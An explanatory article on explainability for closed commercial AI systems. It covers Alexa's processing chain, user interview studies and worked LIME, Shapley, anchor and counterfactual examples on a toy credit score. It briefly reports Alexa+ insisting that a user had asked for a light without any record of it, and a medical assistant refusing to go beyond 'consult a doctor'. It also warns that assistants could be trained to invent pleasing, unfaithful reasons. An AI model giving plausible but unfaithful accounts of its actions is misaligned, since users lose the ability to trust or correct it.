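# Explainability for users of closed commercial AI systems

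## Closed AI systems and what it means to explain them

Explainability in artificial intelligence is the extent to which people can understand how a system works and why it produced a given output. An engineer who has the model, its code and its training data can look for the answer in them. Most people encounter AI in closed systems, which are products whose model, code and training data outsiders cannot inspect. Examples include voice assistants, chatbots, recommendation feeds and credit scores. These people have at most query access, meaning they can send inputs and see outputs, and often they have less. For example, someone refused a loan because of their credit score usually cannot run the score again with a different income to see whether it changes.

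In January 2026, a user of Alexa+, the newest version of Amazon's voice assistant, asked it in a chat why it had switched on a light without being asked. According to Android Authority's *Alexa Plus attempts to gaslight user*, Alexa+ replied that the user had requested the light at 8:38 PM. When the user asked for evidence, it said the request was in the conversation history but missing from its "routine logs". TechRadar's *Maybe you’re developing a case of selective hearing* adds that the user asked to hear the request played back, and that Alexa+ found no recent voice command. Both articles rely on one conversation that the user posted to Reddit. Neither includes a comment from Amazon or mentions anyone checking the account's stored recordings, so Alexa+ may have heard someone else in the house or a television.

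In 2018, a woman near Portland, Oregon, learned that an Echo, Amazon's smart speaker, had recorded a private conversation at home and sent it to one of her husband's employees. She called Amazon, and by her account in Fortune (2018), its engineers went through her logs and confirmed what had happened. *Amazon Explains Why Woman’s Amazon Alexa Device Randomly Recorded* (Pullen, 2018) reprints the company's statement. According to the statement, the Echo woke at a word that sounded like "Alexa", then misheard later parts of the conversation as a "send message" request, a contact's name, and the word "right" when it asked for confirmation.

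### From wake word to reply

Amazon's *Alexa Privacy and Data Handling Overview* (2018) traces a question about the weather in Menlo Park through every stage of processing in that chain.

The device keeps a short stretch of sound in memory, constantly overwriting it, and compares the sound with the acoustic pattern of the wake word. When the two match, it starts streaming audio to Amazon's cloud, where a more powerful detector checks for the wake word again and stops the process if it finds none. Speech recognition software then turns the audio into several candidate texts, such as "What is the weather in menlo park" and "watt is the whether in men lo park", and gives each a confidence score. The system acts on the text with the highest score.

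Language-understanding software then determines what will happen by assigning the text to an intent, a type of command that the system can carry out (here, Weather). It also identifies "Menlo Park" as a place and converts it into a code that a weather service can use. The software sends the intent to a skill, a small program often made by an outside company. The skill receives the content of the request but never the recording. It fetches the forecast and composes a written reply, which Amazon's software converts to speech.

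The owner sees some of this. The table below combines the 2018 overview with Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, which cover the current product.

| Step | What the owner can see | What stays with Amazon or the skill's developer |
|---|---|---|
| Wake word | A light or tone when streaming starts; later, the recording | How closely the sound matched the wake word |
| Transcription | The winning transcript | The rival transcripts and their scores |
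| Matching to a command | Nothing directly | The chosen intent and the details filled in, which Amazon stores for machine learning |
| Skill | Its privacy policy and permissions | Why the system picked this skill when the request named none; the skill's code and records |
| Reply | The text of the reply | How the skill composed it |

The recordings, transcripts and replies are on a page called Review Alexa History, which Amazon recommends for finding out whether Alexa misheard something. An owner who asked about Austin and finds "Boston" in the transcript, for example, has an explanation. Amazon made the same point to a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca. But if the transcript is right and the action is wrong, the fault lies in the matching step or the skill, which the page doesn't explain. (Alexa has also had a spoken "Why did you do that?" feature.) Researchers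 use the word "legibility" for whether people can read and make sense of the data held on them and how it is used. The page provides only part of this, because it doesn't show how the matching step or the skill used the transcript.

Legibility also conflicts with privacy. *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon* (Paul, 2025) quotes a company statement stressing that customers can still choose not to save their recordings. Under that setting, Amazon deletes the audio after processing the request but keeps the transcript for 30 days after the last exchange in the chat. The owner can then no longer compare the transcript with what anyone said.

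Failures are common enough for this to matter. *Ignorance is Bliss?* (Seymour and Such, 2023) cites a study of logs from the older Alexa in which 26% of requests came right after another one, a typical sign that the first had failed. Of the remaining requests, 9.6% were misfires or speech that the system could not process.

### What a language model changes

Werner Vogels, Amazon's technology chief, recalls in All Things Distributed's *Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces* (2025) that developers for the older Alexa had to list in advance the phrases people might use. Alexa+ instead interprets what people say with large language models, which learn to interpret and produce language from vast amounts of text. It is now a mass-market product, and Hively reports in *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* (2026) that every Amazon Prime member gets it free.

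In the engineering post introducing Alexa+, Amazon describes a router that sends each request to whichever model suits it, including Amazon's own Nova and Anthropic's Claude. The model can then call several outside services in sequence, so a user can book a table and text a friend about it with one sentence. Where a company offers no software connection for a task, Alexa+ can operate its website as a person would. Amazon organises all this into "experts", which it defines as groups of systems, capabilities, software connections and instructions.

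The change makes it harder to find out why something happened. The older matching step left a compact record of the sentence, the intent and the place, which an engineer could read to find the mistake. A log of Alexa+ could still show which model handled a request and which calls it made, but not the model's reason for making them. Repeating the request is also a weaker test, because language models, as Amazon concedes, "often give different answers to the same questions". The company adds that they sometimes hallucinate, meaning that they produce false statements fluently. It considers this unacceptable for controlling devices in the home, so it built systems to tie answers to reliable data.

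Joining Alexa+ also turns on Follow Up Mode, which lets people continue without repeating the wake word. Amazon warns in its FAQs that the assistant may mistake a remark to someone else in the room for a request. Such a mistake could explain the lamp, and it would also have left a recording for the history page. Amazon separately keeps records of the actions Alexa took, sometimes even after the owner deletes the recordings and transcripts, but the FAQs do not list these records among the items shown on the history page.

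The owner has gained a fluent answer to "why". It is a post-hoc explanation, meaning an account of an output that is produced afterward and separately from the computation that made the output. The account may not be based on any record of that computation.

### What disclosure would cure

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity. First, companies keep their systems secret. Second, most people lack the technical knowledge to read code or a model. Third, machine-learning models work in ways that do not correspond to human reasoning, so even experts with full access struggle to follow them.

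If Amazon published everything it holds on the lamp, the records could well explain why the light came on, since the log might show a misheard remark or a faulty skill. Even with the log, the owner might still need a plain-language explanation or an expert's help to understand it. But if the log showed that a language model had turned on the light without a request, the owner could download the model's billions of numerical settings and still not know why.

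In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) draws on Burrell but does not treat the public's lack of knowledge as a separate source of opacity. He also splits the difficulty of the technology in two: a model can be inscrutable in itself, and a product can be too complex because of everything around the model. OpenAI's release of the language model GPT-4 is the example. The company published a technical paper of about 100 pages and a 60-page account of risks, but did not disclose the model's training data or size. Even someone who read every page could not easily tell whether a given behaviour came from the training data, the later fine-tuning or the filters in the finished product.

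Disclosure can be useful even when a model is inscrutable, because many complaints about closed systems concern facts that somebody at the company could look up, such as which data the system used, which component acted, or which rule applied. Companies have reasons to withhold some of these facts, since competitors could exploit them and people could use them to game a score, but the difficulty of understanding neural networks is not another reason for secrecy.

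### Who is asking, and about what

Lazar defines explaining as communicating information that lets a particular audience reach a justified understanding, so an explanation that satisfies an expert can be useless to a layperson. COMPAS, a secret program that scores criminal defendants and informs US decisions about pretrial detention, has at least five such audiences.

- The judge who reads the score is the **user**, and needs to know whether to rely on it in this case.
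- The defendant is the **decision subject**, a person about whom an automated system decides and who may never touch it. The defendant needs to know which facts raised the score and whether they are true.
- The court is the **deployer**, the organisation that uses the system on or for others, and has to justify using it across thousands of cases.
- **Developers** at Northpointe, the **provider** that makes the system, need to find where an error arose.
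- An **auditor**, such as the journalists at ProPublica who investigated COMPAS for racial bias in 2016, needs evidence that the provider has not selected.

The roles overlap and shift. Amazon both makes and runs Alexa, and a guest whose talk wakes the smart speaker becomes a user by accident. Developers can also be outsiders, since someone who builds an Alexa skill receives the content of a request but cannot check it against the recording.

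These people also ask different kinds of questions. An explanation of the whole system covers how it generally works, for example that an Echo streams audio only after it detects the wake word. An explanation of one output covers why something specific happened, such as a lamp coming on tonight. Seymour and Such distinguish explanations of a single loan decision from an accurate picture of how a device works, which voice assistant owners mostly lack. With good general knowledge of the system, an owner can guess at possible causes but can't tell which one turned on the lamp that evening.

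An explanation given before a decision can describe the rules and data that the system will use, and perhaps predict its output for a sample case. A particular decision can be explained only after the system has made it. A bank that publishes its lending criteria has therefore not told any applicant why it refused them. If it only explains individual refusals, the next applicant has to guess the criteria.

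### Faithful and plausible explanations

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what actually produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing it seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. The two Alexa incidents show the difference. "You asked for it" is a highly plausible reason for a light to come on, because that is how voice-controlled lights usually come on. It is faithful only if a request really triggered the action, and the assistant could produce no record of one. Amazon's explanation of the 2018 recording is less plausible, because it requires four mishearings in a row, a sequence the company itself called unlikely. But it came from people who had read the logs, so it is much more likely to be faithful than the assistant's answer about the light.

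Even there, only Amazon had read them. The woman in Portland could judge how plausible the story sounded, but she had to trust the company that it was faithful. Outsiders are generally in the same position, which is awkward because a provider can satisfy its customers with explanations that are merely plausible.

### Why anyone would owe an explanation

The most ordinary reason to explain a closed AI system is to help people use it. People who do not know what a product can do, or why it failed, cannot work around the failure. In *Beyond the Hype*, Joy, Ammari and Sheehan (2025) interviewed nine early buyers of AI assistants such as the Rabbit R1, a pocket device, and found that unmet expectations often led to frustration or abandonment. A sample of nine enthusiasts is too small to show how common this is. The owner of an AI product has roughly the same claim to this kind of explanation as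 any customer has to a manual.

Explanations matter more when AI systems make decisions about people. Someone who receives a bad decision may want recourse, which is the ability to get a better decision next time by changing their circumstances, or contestability, which is the ability to show that the decision was wrong and have it reversed. Suppose a bank rejects an applicant because of large debts. If the debts are real, the applicant needs to know how much to pay off. But if they belong to someone with the same name, advice on paying them off doesn't help, and the applicant needs to see the record. Some legal systems support these needs with a right to explanation.

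Lazar offers a further reason, which applies even if no one has suffered a bad decision. Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. Such power is in tension with liberty, equality and collective self-government, so those who govern must use it for good ends, by proper procedures, and with authority from the people they govern. People cannot give or withdraw that authority if they cannot tell how the power is used. Lazar imagines a town whose computer secretly picks 100 litter constables at random and keeps no record. A constable who orders a passer-by to pick something up cannot prove any right to give the order, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to confer that right.

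The powerful therefore owe explanations to the political community first, and to decision subjects as members of it. A defendant whom a court rightly detained may have no complaint about a secret score, but everyone else still does. It also follows that the powerful can often meet this duty by explaining the decision system rather than each decision, provided that a reasonably competent citizen could use the explanation to check that the power is legitimate. Other philosophers, including Kate Vredenburgh, start from the individual's right to an explanation. Lazar's view is closer to theirs than it looks, because his idea of proper procedure includes letting people who face an adverse decision see the evidence and reasons for it and defend themselves.

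The argument covers only power that governs, and the need for explanation grows with the stakes. It applies to COMPAS but not to a bedside lamp. Social media feeds are harder to place, since one post's position on one screen matters little while the ranking of all posts can shape a country's public debate. For feeds, Lazar argues that explaining the system as a whole is more urgent than explaining a single post's position.

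## What users ask of a system they cannot inspect

A duty to explain does not specify what the explanation should contain. Researchers have mainly studied this by interviewing people who use AI products or the designers who build them. These studies usually include nine to 34 people, so they can identify questions and misunderstandings but not measure how common they are.

### A bank of questions

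In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) treated an explanation as the answer to a question and set out to list the questions. They started by sorting existing methods of post-hoc explanation by what each shows a person, such as a ranking of important factors or a similar past case, and worked out which questions each kind could answer. They took several categories of question from Brian Lim and Anind Dey, who had collected people's questions about software that reacts to its surroundings. The resulting bank has nine types of question.

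They then tried out the question bank on 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM, whose products included tools for doctors, sales teams and supply-chain managers. The designers went through the questions on cards and said whether their users asked them. Those who had time also ranked the cards. The table gives an example of each question type, using a bank loan.

| Question type | Example | What the IBM designers reported |
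|---|---|---|
| Why | Why did the bank refuse me? | Often ranked first; came up for every product |
| Why not | Why didn't it approve me, as it did last year? | Common after a surprise; designers lacked good methods for answering it |
| What if | What if I earned more? | Ranked low |
| How to get another result | What would I have to change to get the loan? | Ranked low, though designers could see uses for it |
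| How to keep this result | How much more could I borrow and still qualify? | Ranked low |
| How it works overall | What does the bank's system look at? | Came mostly from people who check or adjust the system |
| Data | What past loans did the system learn from? | Came up when people started using a product |
| Output | What can I do with this score? | Also came up early |
| Reliability | How often is it wrong? | Repeatedly ranked last |

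The interviews produced 170 user questions, and the question bank already covered 124 of them. Another 22 made sense for only one product. The remaining 24 extended the bank and included questions about how the system would change, what a term meant, and how other people had fared with it.

People do care about reliability, despite the result in the last row. The designers disliked accuracy figures because laypeople find them hard to interpret, and because a product may do worse in use than in tests. Their users wanted to know whether the system was good enough for a particular job and what kind of mistake it tended to make. One designer pointed out that doctors will put up with many false alarms from a system if it doesn't miss tumours.

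The low ranking of "what if" and "how to get another result" is also weak evidence. Few commercial products answered these questions at the time, and Liao and colleagues note that people may start asking for a type of explanation once they know it exists. IBM's products also mostly helped professionals with their work. Someone whose bank has just turned them down has a much stronger reason to ask how to get a different result than a supply-chain manager does.

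The study relied entirely on designers at one company to say what users want, and designers have concerns besides users' needs. Some had to protect proprietary data, or feared that an explanation would expose reasoning that users would find outdated or wrong. Only 37.5% of the products explained individual decisions, although the designers often ranked questions about those decisions first.

### Contrastive and selective answers

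The computer scientist Tim Miller (not the Miller who co-wrote *Questioning the AI*) reviewed social science research on how people explain things to each other. As Liao and colleagues summarise his findings, people want contrastive explanations, which tell them why one thing happened instead of another, typically the thing they expected. They also want selective explanations, which pick one or two causes from a potentially endless list.

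Suppose someone asks a smart speaker for the kitchen light and the bedroom light comes on. A good explanation is that the speaker transcribed "kitchen" as "bedroom", because this identifies the step that made the result differ from what the owner expected and suggests what to do next. A bad explanation is that the speaker detected its wake word, turned the request into text, recognised a lighting command and sent it to a bulb, all of which would also be true if the kitchen light had come on. An owner who had said nothing and expected no light would need a different explanation, such as that the speaker had responded to a voice on the television.

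LIME is a popular technique for feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. In a tool for managing sales stock, one IBM designer found that LIME could attribute a prediction of poor sales to a garment's boot cut but couldn't show whether a skinny cut would have sold better. Designers of text products had similar trouble when they highlighted the words behind an answer, because the highlighting could make a mistake look even stranger. These problems arise partly because the software often has no information about what the user expected. Liao and colleagues therefore suggest interactive explanations, in which users can name the alternative they had in mind and ask follow-up questions.

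Selecting which causes to explain is also risky, especially in closed systems, because when several causes contributed to a failure, the provider can mention only the one that reflects best on itself. "The speaker misheard you" and "our last update made mishearing more likely" could both be true, but an owner who is told only the first would have no reason to suspect the second.

### What people think is inside

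The questions people ask also depend on their mental model, or how they think a product works. In *Like Having a Really bad PA*, Luger and Sellen (2016) interviewed 14 regular users of phone assistants, mostly Apple's Siri. Half said they did not know what their assistant could do. Most were unsure whether the assistant learned from them, so they couldn't tell whether to change how they spoke or wait for it to adapt.

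Less technical users started with higher expectations and tended to blame themselves when a request failed, while more technical users blamed the technology and kept trying other wordings. Two to six failures at an important task usually settled a user's opinion. After that, Luger and Sellen report, people often kept the assistant for simple jobs such as setting reminders. They had little way to tell whether a request had failed because of their accent, their choice of words or the limits of the product.

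Smart speakers also raise the question of where people's words go. Requests to Alexa pass through Amazon's cloud, and some go on to outside developers. Abdi, Ramokapane and Such (2019), in *More than Smart Speakers*, asked 17 owners of Amazon and Google speakers to describe what happens to a request. Of the 13 who used built-in features such as weather reports, ten thought the speaker itself did the processing. Ten of the 11 who used skills made by outside companies left those companies out of their descriptions. Five of the six who controlled other devices thought the speaker communicated with those devices directly.

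Participants' understanding of storage was just as incomplete. About half thought the speaker stored their data locally, and nobody knew how long the company kept it. None of those who used third-party skills or devices mentioned that the makers could see their data, even though the interviewers asked about this kind of sharing. Many did suspect that Amazon or Google passed data to advertisers, often reasoning from scandals elsewhere, such as Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data.

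For *Alexa, Are You Listening?* (2018), Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub spoke to 17 smart speaker owners and 17 people who had decided against buying one. Many owners reasoned the company could not be recording everything, because storing and searching so much audio would cost too much. Others thought they were too boring to spy on. One assumed the speaker recorded everything, but this didn't bother them.

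Three owners pointed to the log of their recordings as proof that the speaker kept only their commands. A non-owner replied, in effect, that the speaker might be recording other conversations too. The non-owner had the better argument, because a log can show the recordings that the company kept and chose to display, but it can't rule out others. People had the same doubt about the mute button. Eleven owners knew about it but only two used it, and nine said their first instinct would be to unplug the speaker. One considered this safer "because I understand how electricity works".

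People coped mostly by using the speaker less. Some of the participants whom Abdi and colleagues interviewed refused to shop by voice, looked up illnesses on a computer instead, or switched the speaker off during private conversations. None of the participants had taken technical precautions, and many did not know of any. In the 2018 interviews, none of the owners reported in a week of diaries that they had done anything to protect their privacy from the speaker. Eleven looked through their recordings out of curiosity or for fun, and only one had deleted any. Another used them to check what house sitters had been asking, so a log that helps an owner understand the product can also expose what everyone else in the house says to it.

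When a smart speaker fails, its owner has few ways to investigate. Avdic and Vermeulen (2019), in *Studying Breakdowns in Interactions with Smart Speakers*, surveyed 117 people and interviewed 12 owners. People typically repeated the command, often after walking up to the speaker, or reached for their phone. One owner's speaker stopped recognising a request for the light in a particular room, and he couldn't tell whether an update to the speaker or to the bulbs had caused the problem. Three interviewees said they would like the speaker to offer alternative interpretations of what they had said, and the others liked the idea when the researchers raised it. Amazon's speech recognition already produced alternative transcripts in 2018, so adding this to Alexa need not require a new invention.

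These problems persist with assistants built on language models. Joy and colleagues interviewed nine early buyers, who were uncertain about what their assistants could do, how to talk to them, and whether to treat them as tools or companions. One asked his Rabbit R1 to play anything but the Beatles, got the Beatles, and concluded that its responses were pre-programmed. His test could not confirm this, since a language model can also get such an instruction wrong. Another asked Docus, a medical assistant, about a drug interaction and was told only to consult a doctor, even though he was willing to accept disclaimers or provide more data.

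### How the wanted explanation changes with risk

Mathur, Zubatiy and colleagues (2026), in *Sometimes You Need Facts, and Sometimes a Hug*, showed storyboards to 11 couples and one woman who took part alone, all aged 65 to 78. Twelve of the 23 participants had mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking less severe than dementia. In the storyboards, a fictional home robot called Rosey gives a routine reminder or an emergency alert and then explains why. Participants chose one reminder scenario and one emergency scenario and discussed four explanations for each, all based on different sources of information. The explanations for two of the scenarios were roughly as follows.

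| Source | Reminder to stretch | Alert about smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier conversations | You told me yesterday that you felt sore | You told me last week that you forgot to turn off the stove |
| Sensors | Your watch shows you have sat for over an hour | The smoke detector went off and the kitchen is hot |
| Inferred activity | You haven't moved around all morning | You came to the laundry room with food still cooking |
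| Confidence score | I'm about 85% sure it's a good time | I'm about 95% sure I detected smoke |

For reminders, explanations that drew on earlier conversations received the largest share of positive ratings. Participants found them caring, and some liked the idea of an assistant that could remember things for them if their memory got worse. In emergencies, explanations based on sensor readings did best. People wanted to know what was happening and what to do, and one man said he would be angry if the robot were too sweet while his kitchen might be on fire. A woman whose husband had once left the stove on worried that repeated, overly polite warnings would make him feel worse about his memory.

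Confidence scores did worst in both situations. Participants asked what the number was based on, and one thought it made the robot sound overconfident. The researchers had deliberately left all facts about the person and the home out of this version, so the result doesn't show that older people dislike numbers as such. A score with a reason attached might have done better, as some of the more technical participants said. One of them suggested replacing percentages with broad levels of confidence.

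Participants also saw the four explanations as parts of a conversation. Several wanted a short reason first and more detail if they asked for it. One asked whether the robot would know when his watch had given it a false heart rate. He suggested that the robot mention the watch's past problems and ask whether he felt all right, which would let him correct the explanation.

### When, how much and by which channel

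Abdi and colleagues recommend that designers of privacy notices for voice assistants consider four factors from earlier research: timing, delivery channel, form, and the choices offered. These factors also apply to explanations, and the interviews provide some guidance on them.

When people start using a product, they want to know what it can do and what data it uses. They want to know about a particular output when it surprises them. Explaining every output would get in the way. A designer of a medical imaging product told Liao and colleagues that doctors cared most about not having their workflow interrupted.

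A brief reason, with the option to ask for more, seems right for routine events. An alert should include its reason from the start, because the reason helps people judge how fast to act. A participant in the storyboard sessions said that hearing "your husband might have fallen" would only worry her. If the robot added that it had heard a thud and then no movement for five minutes, she would know to respond immediately.

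Products should also give an unprompted explanation when they do something that nobody requested, because owners can't ask about an event they don't know about. Even knowing may not be enough. Avdic and Vermeulen interviewed a man who saw on his phone, while on holiday, that his speaker had turned on the lights at home. He had no way to turn them off, and they stayed on for a week. He worried about what would happen with an oven. In such a case, an off switch in the notification would be more useful than a better explanation of the cause.

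Speech suits short reasons for people whose hands are busy, but it disappears at once and anyone in the room can hear it. Mathur and colleagues suggest silent summaries, phone notifications or private logs for sensitive matters. A screen is also better for anything the user needs to check. The phone users in the 2016 interviews wanted visual confirmation of complex tasks, and ten of the 17 speaker owners interviewed in 2019 disliked buying things they could not see. The obvious choices to give users are which information an explanation may mention and who else may receive it. Some of the older participants wanted to share explanations with their children, while one wanted explanations to leave out finances.

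### Why preferences are not enough

People can ask only about things they know exist. An owner who thinks a smart speaker sends commands directly to a lamp will not ask what data the lamp's manufacturer keeps. A company could therefore answer every question its customers ask and still leave their most important misunderstandings uncorrected.

Preferences also change with use. Almost all the people Luger and Sellen interviewed had begun by playing with their assistant and enjoying its jokes, and they became less forgiving once they relied on it for real tasks. A storyboard session lasts about 90 minutes, which is too short to show whether participants who liked a chatty reminder would still like it after hearing it every morning for six months. Researchers would need to study households over months to find that out, and they would need experiments that measure what people do to learn whether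 an explanation helps anyone catch a mistake.

The storyboards also leave out whether the explanation is true. Participants saw four reasons for the same reminder and could pick the one they liked. In a real product, perhaps only one of them would be the real reason. If the watch triggered the reminder to stretch, "you told me you felt sore" is a kind and plausible explanation, but it isn't why the robot spoke. Explanations of that type received the largest share of positive ratings for reminders, so a company that optimised for such ratings could end up training its assistant to make up nicer reasons.

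## How explanations are computed from inputs and outputs alone

Anyone who can query a closed system can look for the reason behind an output by changing part of the input and checking whether the output changes. The best-known post-hoc explanation methods do this, but they try different changes and summarise the results differently, so they can give different explanations of the same decision even when every calculation is correct.

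### A credit score with three inputs

Suppose a lender relies on a closed credit score that works like this:

score = 300 + 100·I + 50·A + 100·I·D

I is 1 if the applicant has sufficient income, A is 1 if they have a stable address, D is 1 if they have no missed payments, and each is 0 otherwise. Because the last term multiplies I by D, a clean payment record adds 100 points only for people with sufficient income. The lender approves loans at 450 points or more. One applicant has 0 on all three features, so they score 300 and the lender refuses the loan.

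An outsider can't see the formula, but with query access they could send in all eight possible applicants.

| Income (I) | Address (A) | No missed payments (D) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 300 | Refused |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 300 | Refused |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 350 | Refused |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 350 | Refused |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 400 | Refused |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 450 | Approved |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 500 | Approved |
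| 1 | 1 | 1 | 550 | Approved |

Real credit scores have too many inputs for anyone to list every combination, so explanation methods have to work from a sample of them. Since refused applicants can rarely query the model, the lender or an auditor would have to run these methods.

### LIME fits a simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME on the assumption that a complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of a single case. It works in four steps:

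1. Make many altered copies of the input, for example by switching some of the applicant's features.
2. Query the system with each copy and record the output.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a simple model to the recorded outputs, usually a weighted sum of a few features, with errors on nearby copies counting most.

In symbols, LIME picks the simple model g that minimises

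Σ π(z)·[f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the closed system's output for an altered copy z, π(z) is the weight of that copy, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as a cap on the number of features. The weight is exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the copy's distance from the original and the user chooses the width σ.

Suppose the weight halves with each changed feature, so the refused applicant counts 1, an applicant who differs in one feature counts ½, and so on. The best fit to the eight scores, rounded, is

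g = 289 + 133·I + 50·A + 33·D

The 50 for address is exact, because a stable address always adds 50 points. The other two numbers are compromises, because a weighted sum can't express that the payment record counts only alongside sufficient income. The fit instead spreads part of that bonus over both features. A clean payment record alone gains an applicant nothing, so it would be wrong to read the 33 as the reward for it.

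Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful weighted sum when a model behaves irregularly even close to the case, and they suggest showing users an estimate of the fit. That estimate wouldn't help much here, because the fit accounts for about 91% of the weighted variation in scores and still misleads about payments. The result also depends on the chosen width. If each changed feature cut the weight to a tenth instead of a half, the number for payments would fall from 33 to 9.

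LIME has been most convincing as a tool for finding mistakes. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a program that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy, a figure that alone would have given a developer no reason to worry. The explanations highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from message headers and had nothing to do with either topic.

### Shapley values divide up a difference

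Shapley values come from a 1953 result in game theory about how to divide winnings among players who earned them together. To explain a prediction, researchers treat the features as players and divide the gap between that prediction and a reference among them. The reference is usually the average prediction, as in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019). The arithmetic is easier to follow if the reference is instead a single applicant who has 1 on every feature and scores 550, which leaves a gap of 250 points to explain.

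The reference applicant can be turned into the refused one by changing one feature at a time, in any of six orders. Removing sufficient income lowers the score by 200 points if the payment record is still clean, because the payment bonus disappears too, and by only 100 if the record has already gone bad. Each case occurs in three of the six orders, so the average loss from income is 150 points. Changing the payment record lowers the score by 100 points if it happens before the income change and by nothing if it happens after, which averages 50. Changing the address lowers the score by 50 points in every order. The three average losses add up to 250 points.

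The general formula for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

S is a set of features that have already changed, |S| is the number of features in S, n is the total number of features, and v(S) is the score after those changes. The sum runs over every set S that does not contain feature i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S change before i. For income, this gives ⅓·200 + ⅙·200 + ⅙·100 + ⅓·100 = 150 points lost.

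In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proved that only this division has three properties at once: the parts add up to the output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. LIME with its usual weights lacks at least one of these properties. In the credit example, its fitted model gives the refused applicant 289 points instead of 300.

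The exact calculation needs every combination of features, which is over a million for 20 features. SHAP, the set of methods that Lundberg and Lee introduced, includes an estimate that keeps LIME's procedure but replaces the weights. A copy with k of the n features present gets the weight

(n − 1) / [C(n, k)·k·(n − k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from n. The formula gives infinite weight to the copies with none or all of the features, which forces the fit to match both ends exactly. With three features, the six copies in between all get a weight of ⅓, and the fit reproduces the losses of 150, 50 and 50. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that the choice of weights significantly affects how a combined effect is divided among features, as it does here for the payment record.

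Shapley values also depend on which applicant is used as the reference. If the reference applicant has sufficient income, a stable address and a missed payment, and scores 450, the losses are 100 points for income, 50 for address and none for payments. A lender could therefore keep the payment record out of the explanation by choosing this reference.

### Anchors look for a sufficient reason

A list of weights doesn't show how far it applies. In a film review, "not" helps to make "not bad" positive, but a reader who concluded that "not" is a positive word would misjudge "not good". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, therefore replaced the weights with a rule. An anchor is a set of conditions that the original case meets and that almost guarantees the same output whatever the other features are. Formally, its precision must reach a threshold, which they set at 95%:

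precision(R) = P[f(z) = f(x), given that z meets R] ≥ 0.95

Here x is the original case, z is an altered copy and R is the rule. If several rules qualify, the method chooses the one with the highest coverage, which is the share of all copies that meet the rule.

Suppose all eight credit applicants are equally likely. The lender refuses five of the eight overall, three of the four with no stable address, and three of the four with missed payments. It refuses all four with insufficient income, so "insufficient income" is an anchor that covers half the applicants. "No stable address and a missed payment" also guarantees refusal but covers only a quarter of them.

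For larger problems, the search starts with an empty rule, adds one condition at a time and keeps the ten most promising candidates. To use fewer queries, it compares the leading rules with the next-best ones only until the difference is clear. For a model that predicted whether loans would go bad, one anchor was a FICO credit score of 649 or less.

Rules also made people more careful. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students to predict a model's outputs for new cases or say that they didn't know. After one explanation of a model that predicted people's incomes, students shown an anchor were right every time they made a prediction, while those shown a LIME explanation were right 68% of the time. But the anchor group made predictions in only 43% of cases, compared with 89% for the LIME group. On a model that predicted reoffending, both groups were right about 98% of the time.

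Anchors work poorly when a case is close to the boundary between two outputs. For one man whom the income model put just above its threshold, the anchor needed nine conditions, including his age range, race and occupation. The rule was correct but showed little more than that almost any change would have flipped the result.

### Counterfactuals look for a change that works

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, began with what a person could do with an explanation. A counterfactual explanation for a refused borrower might be that the bank would have approved the loan if their income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. To find one, the researchers search for an altered input x′ that minimises

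λ·[f(x′) − y]² + d(x, x′)

The first part penalises missing the target output y, and the second penalises distance from the original input x. The search raises λ until the output is close enough to the target. Wachter and colleagues measure distance by dividing the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies in the data, then adding up the results. This makes features in different units, such as pounds and years, comparable and favours answers that change only a few features.

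For the credit example, it is enough to count the changed features. No single change is enough for approval, since income alone brings the score to 400, an address to 350 and a clean payment record to 300. When λ is 0.0001, the formula still selects a change in income alone, because the penalty for missing the target is so small. Once λ passes 0.0004, it selects changes to both income and address, which bring the score to exactly 450.

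Combining income with a clean payment record also takes two changes and gives a score of 500, but the formula penalises overshooting the target as much as falling short. A lender should accept any score of at least 450 and report both pairs of changes. Wachter and colleagues likewise recommend offering several counterfactuals, because the mathematically closest one may involve something the person can't change. For example, a borrower may be able to find a stable address but can't undo a missed payment.

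They tested the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an admission test. The results depended heavily on how distance was measured. A simple version produced impossible earlier grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6. Another version scaled changes in each feature by its typical variation. It changed only the test score for the three white students, but for both Black students it also changed their race to white, which is direct evidence that the model used race. The white students' counterfactuals came from the same model but left race unchanged, so a counterfactual that doesn't mention a feature can't show that the model ignored it.

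Despite the paper's title, its experiments used some inside information about the model. The researchers ran the search with ADAM, an optimiser that follows gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each input. Someone with only query access would have to estimate the gradients from extra queries or search by trial and error.

### Four answers about one refusal

| Method | Question it answers | Answer for the refused applicant |
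|---|---|---|
| LIME | How do the scores of similar applicants vary with each feature? | Income 133, address 50, payments 33 |
| Shapley values | How much of the gap from the reference applicant belongs to each feature? | Income 150, address 50, payments 50 |
| Anchors | What was enough to produce the refusal? | Insufficient income |
| Counterfactuals | What is the smallest change that would win approval? | Income, plus either a stable address or a clean payment record |

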